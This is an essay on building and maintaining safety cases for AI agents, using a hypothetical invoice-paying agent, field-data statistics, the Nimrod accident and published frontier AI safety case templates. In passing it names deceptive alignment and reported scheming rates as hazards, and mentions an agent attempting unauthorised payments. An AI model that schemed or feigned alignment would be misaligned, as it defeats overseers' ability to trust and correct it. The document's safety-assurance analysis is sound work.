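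*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more practical criterion, among others, which counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. Fixes can also distort the estimate. If the company repairs each kind of failure after it first appears, no kind occurs twice, and even ten common hazards will each appear in the log only once. The log should therefore also record when the agent correctly handles a situation that previously caused a failure.

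Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with developers who check the estimate every day and stop testing once they like it. An ordinary confidence bound holds for a number of tasks fixed in advance, so such a developer will stop too early more often than the bound allows. Their remedy works like a bet. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In the simplest version, each task without a new kind multiplies the money by 1.1, and each task with one reduces it to a tenth. If the chance is really 10%, the game is exactly fair:

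0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

If the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%. The developer may therefore stop testing when the gambler reaches 20 euros, however often they have checked the total. Reaching 20 euros takes 32 uneventful tasks in a row. Because early testing usually produces many discoveries, the full method divides the money among many bet sizes and starting points.

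Li and colleagues tested the method on records of real coding agents, drawing at random from a collection of about 5,000 sessions. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That bound would be a very modest assurance for an agent with access to a bank account. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the labelling, the number of fully checked sessions fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943.

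The records are also some evidence of a heavy tail, in which coding agents fail in very many rare ways. At most 1,033 sessions contained failures, and software sorted these failures into 538 kinds, so a typical kind occurred only once or twice. Another way of sorting might produce fewer kinds.

### What a clean record allows

Good-Turing concerns kinds of surprise. A company may also want to know about one defined event that has never happened, such as a payment to a forged account. If the event has probability p in each task, the probability of n tasks without it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence satisfies

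(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. After 200,000 tasks without a forged payment, the company can therefore claim a rate of at most 1.5 forged payments per 100,000 tasks.

This bound and the Good-Turing estimate need nearly the same assumptions. The tasks must be independent, past and future tasks must come from the same mixture, the agent must stay the same, and somebody must notice every event. Using the task as the unit of exposure is also contestable, since one task may be a single invoice and another a whole afternoon's mail.

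The assumption that conditions stay the same is the one most likely to fail for an agent. Li and colleagues point out that if the probability of a new kind of surprise could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws could not help predict the next one. Their method works because, with a fixed system and a fixed mixture of tasks, that probability can only fall as more kinds appear. When the supplier replaces the model, it can rise suddenly.

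### How field evidence goes bad

In their work on safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, Koopman and his co-authors collected errors they had seen developers make when using field experience. Several of these errors become worse when an outside supplier controls the model.

People tend not to report failures that had no consequences. Backup systems make most failures harmless, so fewer are reported, and a developer may then remove a backup because the records show no accidents. Koopman and his co-authors cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as a case where aspects of this played a part. If the invoice company keeps no record of blocked payments, the agent will look equally safe before and after a new model starts trying to pay unregistered accounts every day. If staff report only half of all bad payments, n tasks without a report support an upper bound of 6/n on the rate of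 bad payments, instead of 3/n.

Developers also like to stop counting a failure once they have fixed it. Suppose an agent has made five bad payments in 100,000 tasks, and the company has dealt with each. The company might claim a clean record over all 100,000 tasks and an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000, which is lower than the rate it observed. If the last fix came 10,000 tasks ago, the clean record covers only those 10,000 tasks, and the bound is 30 in 100,000. Even that bound assumes that the company found the real cause of each failure, which is hard when the cause lies in a trained model. The fix for an agent is often a sentence in its instructions, such as "Treat credit notes as deductions". A new model may respond differently to the same sentence, so each change of model puts all the old fixes in doubt.

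Another mistake is to keep counting earlier field experience as evidence after a "small" change. Koopman et al. hold that one bad line of code can cause a catastrophe, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Replacing an agent's model is an extreme example. The company may change only the line of its code that names the model, but the part that makes all the decisions is new.

UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version of the component that produced them. The company could then see how much of its experience comes from the current model. With a new model every six months, each version handles only 12,000 invoices, so a clean record can never support a claim of fewer than one bad payment in 4,000, even if the company runs the agent for twenty years.

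Some of the old evidence still applies. Years of blocked transfers count in favour of the payment tool, provided nobody has changed it, which is a good reason to put important limits in ordinary code. The company can also let the new model propose payments for a few weeks while the old one continues to make them. This shows how the new model handles current mail without risking money, but not how suppliers react to its emails.

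A software supplier could get below the limit of one in 4,000 by pooling data from its customers. A hundred companies of this size would produce 1.2 million tasks in six months, enough for a bound of one in 400,000. But the calculation is valid only if failures are independent, and all hundred agents have the same faults. A weakness to a certain wording won't appear in the pooled record if no fraudster tries that wording during those six months. If every customer switches to a new model on the same day, none can learn from the others, so it would be better to switch a few first.

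### Updating confidence in a claim

Indicators and thresholds show only whether a claim still holds. Several researchers want field data to change the degree of confidence in the claim as well.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use Bayes' theorem for this. Their invented example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates its position on the runway, and a safety mechanism should switch the network off when its estimate goes wrong. In 32 tests before release, the mechanism works 24 times, which gives a reliability of 75%. The operator then allows the network to stay on a little longer, to save time on the runway. In the next ten taxi runs the mechanism fails four times by the original standard. The update adds up the counts:

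(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

When the new figures are entered into a model of how accidents arise, the estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway increases from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category remains "low", so the only visible warning is the ratio of the two numbers, about 1.5. When the operator also relaxes the rule for emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original value and above the permitted level, though no aircraft has left the runway. Safety researchers call this gradual loosening practical drift. The invoice company could drift in the same way by raising its payment limit one year and checking fewer payments the next.

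Denney and Pai acknowledge doubts about applying such methods to very rare events, and trust the ratio more than the probabilities themselves. For agents, adding up counts can also understate the error rate after the model changes. Suppose the old model passed 10,000 tests without an error, and its replacement gets 10 of its first 100 invoices wrong. The combined estimate is 10 errors in 10,100, or about 0.1%, although the new model is failing 10% of the time. The company would have to discard the old counts, or at least give them far less weight, whenever the model changed.

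Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, deliberately depart from Bayes' theorem to get a faster reaction. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

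Ten good observations give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are bad, belief is 0.67 and disbelief 0.17. The method first merges each new batch of observations with the existing opinion, which slowly reduces the uncertainty. If the batch contains violations, the method then immediately shifts some belief to disbelief, so confidence falls faster than it builds.

In a simulated test with a program that detects traffic cones, belief fell when the program missed several cones and recovered slowly afterwards. This suits a safety case better than an average that hardly moves. But the result is no longer a probability in the usual sense, and Herd and colleagues assume that the batches are independent. They also had the true position of every cone from the simulator, whereas the invoice company learns about some bad payments only when a supplier complains, perhaps two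 months later.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system and people who manage its changes. It proposes that an agent's safety case should keep track of changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with machines that contain large general-purpose models, likewise calls for evidence from operation to strengthen or overturn claims, but says that researchers still have to develop principled rules for doing so.

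### When learning in service is acceptable

All these methods can react to an event only after it has happened. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the first occurrence can be. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner accept that a developer will release a car without knowing whether it is as safe as a human driver. In return, they ask that the car be as safe as anyone can measure, that the engineering be rigorous, and that the company have a robust feedback process and a transparent safety culture.

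These conditions are sensible, but none of them limits the damage from a single surprise. If the bank lets the invoice agent pay out no more than 30,000 euros a day, and staff need two working days to notice a problem, one surprise can cost up to 60,000 euros. A company that can afford that loss about three times every two years may reasonably connect the agent and learn from surprises as they occur. If such losses would bankrupt the company, it should lower the daily limit or arrange faster payment checks before connecting the agent.

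Field data come too late and too slowly if a single surprise could be ruinous. To show with 95% confidence that a ruinous payment happens less than once in a million tasks, the company would need to complete three million tasks without one, which would take 125 years. It therefore has to rule out such a payment by design, and can then check in operation that the limit holds. Near misses are especially valuable here, because a blocked transfer of two million euros reveals the same weakness in the agent as a completed one.

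The company should also consider who bears the loss while it learns. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that automated vehicles could reduce total risk while transferring risk from some people to others. Similarly, an invoice agent might save its owner more money than it loses, yet leave a small supplier waiting two months for a payment that went to a fraudster. The supplier never agreed to bear that risk, so the company should at least be ready to send a replacement payment immediately.

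## How safety arguments go wrong, and the proposed remedies

Field data can correct a safety case only if the people in charge of it are willing to find it wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that having to argue for safety makes them less willing. She advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people expected safety cases to solve the offshore industry's problems. After studying safety cases, she argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

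### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a belief and overlook the evidence against it. Whoever writes a safety case knows the conclusion from the start, because the case has to end with "acceptably safe". Leveson (2014) wrote in *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and she blamed this bias.

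A team can make an agent look better than it is without being dishonest, through decisions that are each reasonable but add up to a biased result. Suppose the invoice agent fails 20 of its 500 tests. The team examines the 20 failures and removes 8 because the tests themselves were faulty. Nobody examines the 480 passes, although the agent may have passed some of those tests for the wrong reason.

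Reviewers can also develop the bias. In the same thread, Andrew Rae (2014, *NYTimes*) summarised Leveson as saying that regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same problem. A contributor to the later thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in the assessors who work with safety cases.

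Prescriptive systems also produce wrong conclusions. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that civil aviation prescribes a complex set of checks for software, yet accidents or near misses still occasionally disprove a safety claim. But a developer under prescriptive rules can't leave out a required test because the result might be awkward. Under a goal-based standard, the developer chooses most of the evidence, so the bias can have more influence.

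### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression.

The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the accident, presented the aircraft as safe. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the accident inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known account of a failed safety case.

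The report's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the fatal hazard was on the list all along, as Hazard H73. Three organisations then mishandled it:

- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job.
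- **The Ministry of Defence's project team** didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later classified H73 as "Tolerable".
- **QinetiQ**, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the BAE reports.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is the same argument as citing a million kilometres without a death, and it was even weaker than usual here because BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The first twenty years of flying therefore provided no evidence about that equipment. There was also evidence against the assumption. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which should have been a "wake-up call".

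The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have objected, but they had no part in preparing the safety case. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few of them even knew it existed. He also described reports whose length served to justify the consultants' invoices and to give a "thud factor".

Besides the safety case, the inquiry criticised design flaws from three decades, named individual managers, and blamed the ministry's cost cuts, which included a target of 20% over five years. Confirmation bias explains the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, but it hardly explains why an adviser signed off reports unread or why BAE deliberately kept quiet about the open hazards.

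Both opponents and defenders of safety cases can cite the Nimrod. Its safety case was long and expensive but worthless, yet Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted the ministry to keep the method, write the cases itself with help from front-line staff, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would start from the dangers.

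### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic quotes the sentence in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* and calls it a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so a high accident rate there doesn't show that safety cases cause accidents. Testing that would require comparing similar rigs with and without safety cases.

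The evidence for safety cases is also weak. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, describe many claimed benefits but little empirical evidence for them. They reject some objections, such as the claim that developers always leave writing the case until the end, but take the objection about confirmation bias seriously.

Good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get, even with funding. Suppose an industry averages four major accidents a decade, and safety cases would halve that number. The next decade might then bring two, but an industry that changed nothing would have two or fewer in about 24% of decades by chance. New rules also tend to follow a disaster, when companies are making other improvements too. The invoice company therefore can't justify a safety case by a proven reduction in losses. Its justification has to be more modest: somebody can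 inspect a written argument and find the fault in it.

### What doubt does to a small number

Another standing criticism, which *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists beside confirmation bias, is that safety cases express uncertainty poorly. Bishop and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose the argument claims a failure probability of at most q<sub>L</sub> per task, and the claim has a probability p<sub>L</sub> of being true. If the claim is false, the failure probability is at most q<sub>H</sub>. The probability that the next task fails is then at most

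p<sub>L</sub> × q<sub>L</sub> + (1 − p<sub>L</sub>) × q<sub>H</sub>

If the invoice company claims one bad payment in a million, is 99% sure of its argument, and thinks that the rate would be at most 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong, this gives

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The bound is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. It averages two very different cases. Of a hundred companies with equally good arguments, 99 would make almost no bad payments, and the other might make 240 a year among its 24,000 invoices.

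The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Bound per million tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| Claim one failure in a billion instead of one in a million | 100 |
| Raise confidence in the argument from 99% to 99.9% | 11 |
| Lower the worst case from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| Add a fallback argument | 7 |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger therefore achieves almost nothing. The fallback in the last row is a second argument that applies if the first is wrong. In this example, it gives 95% confidence that the rate would still be at most 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the payment tool checks accounts. Bishop and colleagues recommend such chains of claims. That confidence has to hold when the main argument has failed, so the fallback must not depend on the same assumptions.

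Trouble-free operation also lowers the bound, though Bishop and colleagues warn that this can feel slow. With 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, it takes 1,000 tasks without a failure to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the invoice company starts with 99% confidence, their method gives it a bound of about 3 in a million after one clean month of 2,000 invoices. If it starts with 80% confidence, the bound is about 43 in a million. The clean month alone supports a bound no lower than 1.5 in 1,000, so the bound of 3 in a million comes mostly from the company's initial confidence.

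That confidence is the weak point. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually present an example with a plausible answer and don't test the technique against historical data or in an experiment. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often, and how badly, past safety claims were wrong. Nobody has such a record for AI agents, so a company that writes "99%" is guessing. The company can still use the formula to see that a better fallback is worth more than a main claim with a failure rate ten times lower.

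### Writing the doubts into the case

Authors may overlook reasons against their conclusion, and one remedy is to make them write those reasons down. Engineers call these reasons defeaters. For the lamp above the stage, a report that the same type of clamp slipped last year would be a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence against the claim that the lamp will not fall. The rotten beam is an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the inference from "both parts are sound" to "they won't fail together" without showing that the lamp will fall. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension to Goal Structuring Notation for drawing both kinds.

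In eliminative argumentation, the writer of a safety case lists the reasons to doubt each claim, called defeaters, and gains confidence by removing them one at a time. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, goes further and proposes that the writer argue that the system is unsafe. He compares a safety case to a scientific hypothesis, which people should accept only after someone has challenged it with independent methods and evidence.

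This remedy addresses Leveson's objection well because it makes searching for faults part of the author's job, but it probably doesn't remove confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. An author can also list weak defeaters that are easy to answer. Recording a defeater also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. On the Nimrod, hazard H73 was in effect a defeater that somebody had recorded and left open, and it changed nothing. A record of doubts therefore needs a rule that any open doubt blocks the release unless a named person accepts the risk in writing.

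Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter. It requires a justification so thorough that no new information should change the verdict. Authors may use only a few types of reasoning step and must justify each step. For the lamp, the step from "the clamp and cable must both fail" to "this is very unlikely" would need a reason to believe that they fail independently, and an author looking for that reason would notice the beam. Authors must also search for defeaters, record any they can't remove as residual doubts, and judge the risk of those doubts.

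The invoice company could meet this demand for its payment tool. The tool's code is short, and a reviewer can list what might undermine the account check, including a clerk who enters a false account. The company seems unable to meet the demand for the model's decisions, because every unfamiliar email and every new version of the model brings new information that could change the verdict. The method is still useful there because the company would have to admit that it has large doubts about the model and base its argument mainly on the tool.

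### Independent assessors and named traps

An assessor who didn't write the argument has less reason to defend it. Under the formula, if 1% of arguments like the company's are wrong and an assessor catches half of those, the doubt about an approved argument falls to about 0.5%, and the bound halves. To cut the bound to a tenth, the assessor would have to catch more than nine in ten of the wrong arguments. An assessor who signs without reading the argument, as QinetiQ did, makes people feel safer without lowering the bound.

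Even assessors who read the safety case may check the wrong things. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. UL 4600's independent assessor also concentrates on completeness and traceability, so the company should ask for more. It could pay somebody to look for ways to make the agent lose money, and judge the work by what that person finds.

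Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house. This is compatible with independent review, because insiders can write the case and outsiders can challenge it. The clerks who handle odd invoices every day know things about suppliers that no consultant will find in the documents, and an outsider's career doesn't depend on the agent's success.

Reviewers can also check for seven traps described by Tim Kelly of the University of York, a list that Haddon-Cave recommends. Several would be easy to fall into with an agent. An "apologetic" safety case explains away a fault that the developer doesn't want to repair ("the agent sometimes pays early, but that's OK because…"). An "approximation to the truth" claims that the developer has dealt with all identified hazards, but refers the reader to a log that doesn't fully support the claim. In the "illusion of pictures", a large coloured diagram makes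 a weak argument look strong. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now devotes a chapter of its manual, *MASSC*, to these traps and to the Nimrod.

Named traps, like the pitfalls in UL 4600, make it easier to object to a safety argument, but it is doubtful that they prevent many errors. Lord Cullen's reports on Ladbroke Grove, which began to appear in 2001, had already criticised outsourced, bureaucratic safety cases and superficial audits. BAE started on the Nimrod's safety case the same year.

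### Language models as reviewers

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and few people have the time or skill to review one properly. A language model could read all of it after every change. Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases (a broader category that includes safety cases). One was for an infusion pump that gives patients painkillers. The models produced 960 reviews, and one of the researchers rated each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

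The models' average scores for informativeness were between 1.1 and 2.05 with step-by-step instructions, and between 2.65 and 3.65 without them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, detected that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support beneath it. But the output of all four models sometimes included fabrications, such as nonexistent parts of the diagram, and they missed duplicate labels that the instructions had told them to list.

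The models also graded the cases, and agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Their agreement was between −0.16 and 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A bigger problem is that the researchers had no list of the real faults in each case. Their scores therefore measure how good a review looked to an expert, not what share of those faults it missed, which is what the invoice company would most want to know. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in sound safety cases and counting how many a model finds.

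Other researchers have used models to generate defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, about a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One defeater pointed out that the CERN argument relied solely on one system to detect stray particles from the beam. Two human reviewers had marked each defeater on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. When marking why the cruise control flaws mattered, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%), roughly the same as the 57% or so expected by chance.

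Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the marking and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The result is less impressive than it looks because it appears to count agreement with either reviewer, and the test set consisted mainly of defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. A program could therefore score well by giving nearly everything the top mark. On the cruise control's "why", the program gave the top mark to 40 of 42 items. Measured against one reviewer at a time, its scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

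Rohlinger and colleagues also cite work by Graydon, who found that so-called generated defeaters are often hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in the logic. For example, "the clerk might enter a false account" is a hazard, whereas "the argument assumes that a fraudster can't deceive both the clerk and the agent with the same email" is a flaw in the logic, and probably harder for a model to find. All the models in these trials date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better. These results suggest that a model can produce questions for a human reviewer with little effort, but that its approval is very weak evidence that a safety argument is sound.

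### A minimum of prescribed tests

A regulator can also limit the author's freedom by requiring certain tests in every safety case. Even a lazy assessor can read the result of such a test. The American rules for ordinary cars specify tests for particular safety features. Koopman and Widen call these tests necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Prescriptive rules can do harm when they specify the wrong thing. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes an offshore platform where a regulation required water spray over the whole production deck. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of water, so covering the whole deck required fine nozzles, which salt water kept blocking. Most of the deck couldn't sustain a fire. Larger nozzles over the few dangerous areas would have worked better, but the regulation didn't allow that.

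A rule that the agent must ask a clerk about every new bank account could fail in a similar way. If the clerk gets sixty such questions a day and nearly all are harmless, they will start approving them without looking. Requiring a result, such as "no money reaches the forged account", and including the clerk in the test is safer. For an agent, a short set of such required tests takes little effort and guards against the crudest self-deception, but not against hazards the tests leave out.

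### Who chooses the scenarios?

Most of these faults can also affect the use of a scenario catalogue, even though it contains no persuasive prose. A decision to release an agent because it passed depends partly on the claim that the scenarios and pass marks are enough. Whoever chose the scenarios has made that claim, often without writing it down.

Confirmation bias can affect the choice of scenarios as easily as it affects an argument. A developer who believes the agent is safe will tend to pick situations it was built for, set the pass mark slightly below its current score, and discard tests that seem unfair. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway would probably have left a fuel overflow next to a hot pipe out of a scenario catalogue. The calculation of doubt also applies to a catalogue, with p<sub>L</sub> as the probability that it represents the real work closely enough.

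The catalogue does have an advantage if somebody else chooses the scenarios, as testing bodies partly do for lane-keeping systems, because the developer can't then select favourable evidence. But whoever chooses them can also overlook something, and if a whole industry uses the same catalogue, every product may have the same untested weakness. Safety cases at least differ between companies, and they give reasons that a reader can dispute, which a bare list of scenarios does not.

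The invoice company could reduce the problem by having its auditor and clerks choose the scenarios, since they will have to deal with the bad payments. They could also write beside each scenario which claim it tests, so that the company can check the list for claims that no scenario tests.

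## Safety cases written for AI systems so far

The invoice company would save a lot of work if it could copy an existing safety case. Since 2024, researchers have published proposals, sketches and templates for AI systems, and OpenAI says it now uses safety cases for its models. UL 4600 is a useful standard for judging all of these. Under UL 4600, the developer should state what the case covers, deal with unknowns, tie indicators to claims, correct the case with field data, and have someone independent check it.

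### The first proposals

Two papers from 2024 shaped most later work. According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer et al. focused on whether a system is safe to deploy for a certain period, and set the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl et al. argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Their proposal does not cover companies that build products on these models, like the invoice company.

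Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote a template for an "inability argument". The argument is that if tests show a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the model is safe in that respect however people use it. This argument hardly helps with the invoice agent, which has to be able to move money to do its job. It also fails once a model has the ability being tested. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

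### The model and the system around it

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that work on frontier safety cases focuses too much on what a model can do and too little on where people use it. Their proposal, from the University of York, calls for safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. A grounded case builds on established safety practice, which starts from hazards.

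An integrated safety case connects technical claims with claims about people. Habli and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors need to know that it won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers try to prevent this by penalising the model for such recommendations during training. If the two groups make their arguments separately, nobody may notice that the penalty covers only some of the patients the doctors had in mind.

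The BIG argument has four parts, which the invoice company could fill in as follows:

| Part of the argument | Possible content for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Whether small suppliers bear risks that benefit only the company |
| System safety | The payment tool, the clerk, the payment limits and the monitoring |
| Model trained for one purpose | A program that reads the amounts on scanned invoices, if there is one |
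| General-purpose model | The supplier's tests and outside attempts to make the language model misbehave |

This suits the company much better than a case about the model alone, because its best evidence is about the payment tool. It still depends on the model's supplier for the last part.

### A criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues have a different complaint about the frontier literature. (Habli is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions.) They say the literature mostly treats a system as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. For a language model, such decisions might include removing knowledge about weapons from the training data, or asking before development starts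 whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the reasoning of some of the published arguments. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also question the high threshold for harm. A badly specified goal is a well-known hazard in AI, and they ask whether it counts as one only when it could cost billions, a threshold that nothing the invoice agent does would meet.

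Clymer et al. also suggested writing a "risk case" to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This objection is weak, because an opposing document could still help counter confirmation bias even if the ministry didn't want one.

Some alignment researchers reject the whole method. Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development, so his criticism applies to cases written at the end of development.

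Their own worked example starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below it are two hazards. One is that the model helps somebody to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The argument then covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, a basic version of the reasoning goes like this:

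1. The training data contain relevant knowledge, and there is too much text to remove all of it.
2. Training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not reliably.
3. Training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers reduces the remaining risk.
4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

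It is difficult to decide how small the remaining risk has to be. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite, and no system could pass. Feakins and colleagues therefore use the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A reviewer can then dispute whether the developer has reached that point. For example, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and a reviewer could ask why the developer shouldn't spend another month reducing it further.

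The example is a good model for the layout of a case. But its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it doesn't show that any one of them is safe. Its top goal is also still to avoid catastrophe, although the paper criticises others for ignoring smaller harms.

### A template from Australia

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, are more doubtful that the old methods carry over to AI. Most of them work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They argue that traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. There is often no certified system or agreed right answer to compare the model with. A supplier may also change the model without notice, so a product's owner, such as the invoice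 company, can't freeze the assessed version.

They sort the material of a safety case into types. Claims may be assertions, constraints or statements about capability. "The payment tool rejects accounts that aren't in the register" would be a constraint. Arguments may demonstrate something, compare, explain a cause, weigh a risk or appeal to a norm. Evidence comes in seven families, which may overlap. The examples for the invoice agent below are only illustrations:

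| Evidence family | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Results of the 500 test invoices |
| Mechanistic | Signals inside the model that go with suspicion of fraud |
| Comparative | The error rate of clerks who do the same work |
| Expert-driven | A fraud investigator's review |
| Formal methods | A proof about the account check in the payment tool |
| Operational or field data | Payments that the tool blocked last month |
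| Model-based | A simulation of a month's mail |

A company that goes through this table will notice if all its evidence is of one kind, but the table doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

Where there is no agreed right answer, Lee and colleagues offer a pattern based on marginal risk, the change in risk when an AI system replaces what people did before. If clerks get three payments in a thousand wrong, the company could claim that the agent does no worse. This is practical, but an average error rate doesn't show how much more easily a fraudster can reuse a trick on the agent than on a series of clerks.

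The template also comes with a plan for institutions. A software "builder" would update the safety case after every round of tests, a "validator" would let a government body or accredited firm check it, and a "registry" would store approved cases so that oversight bodies can compare them. The registry would reduce the secrecy around UL 4600 assessments, at least for those bodies. The builder is riskier, because people can easily neglect to read a safety case that is updated automatically.

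### Old methods or new ones?

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Feakins and colleagues concede that mathematical proof methods will struggle with large neural networks, and Lee and colleagues keep the familiar structure of claims, arguments and evidence. They differ most on how much a record of careful development is worth as evidence of safety. If developers can't predict what a training decision will do to a model, a record of the decision proves little, and the safety case has to rely mostly on tests after training. But when developers can predict the effects fairly well, relying on those tests means waiting until the model is trained to find problems they could have foreseen.

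Both sides are probably right about different parts of the invoice agent. The company designs the payment tool and can justify each design decision, but it learns what the model does mainly by watching the model run.

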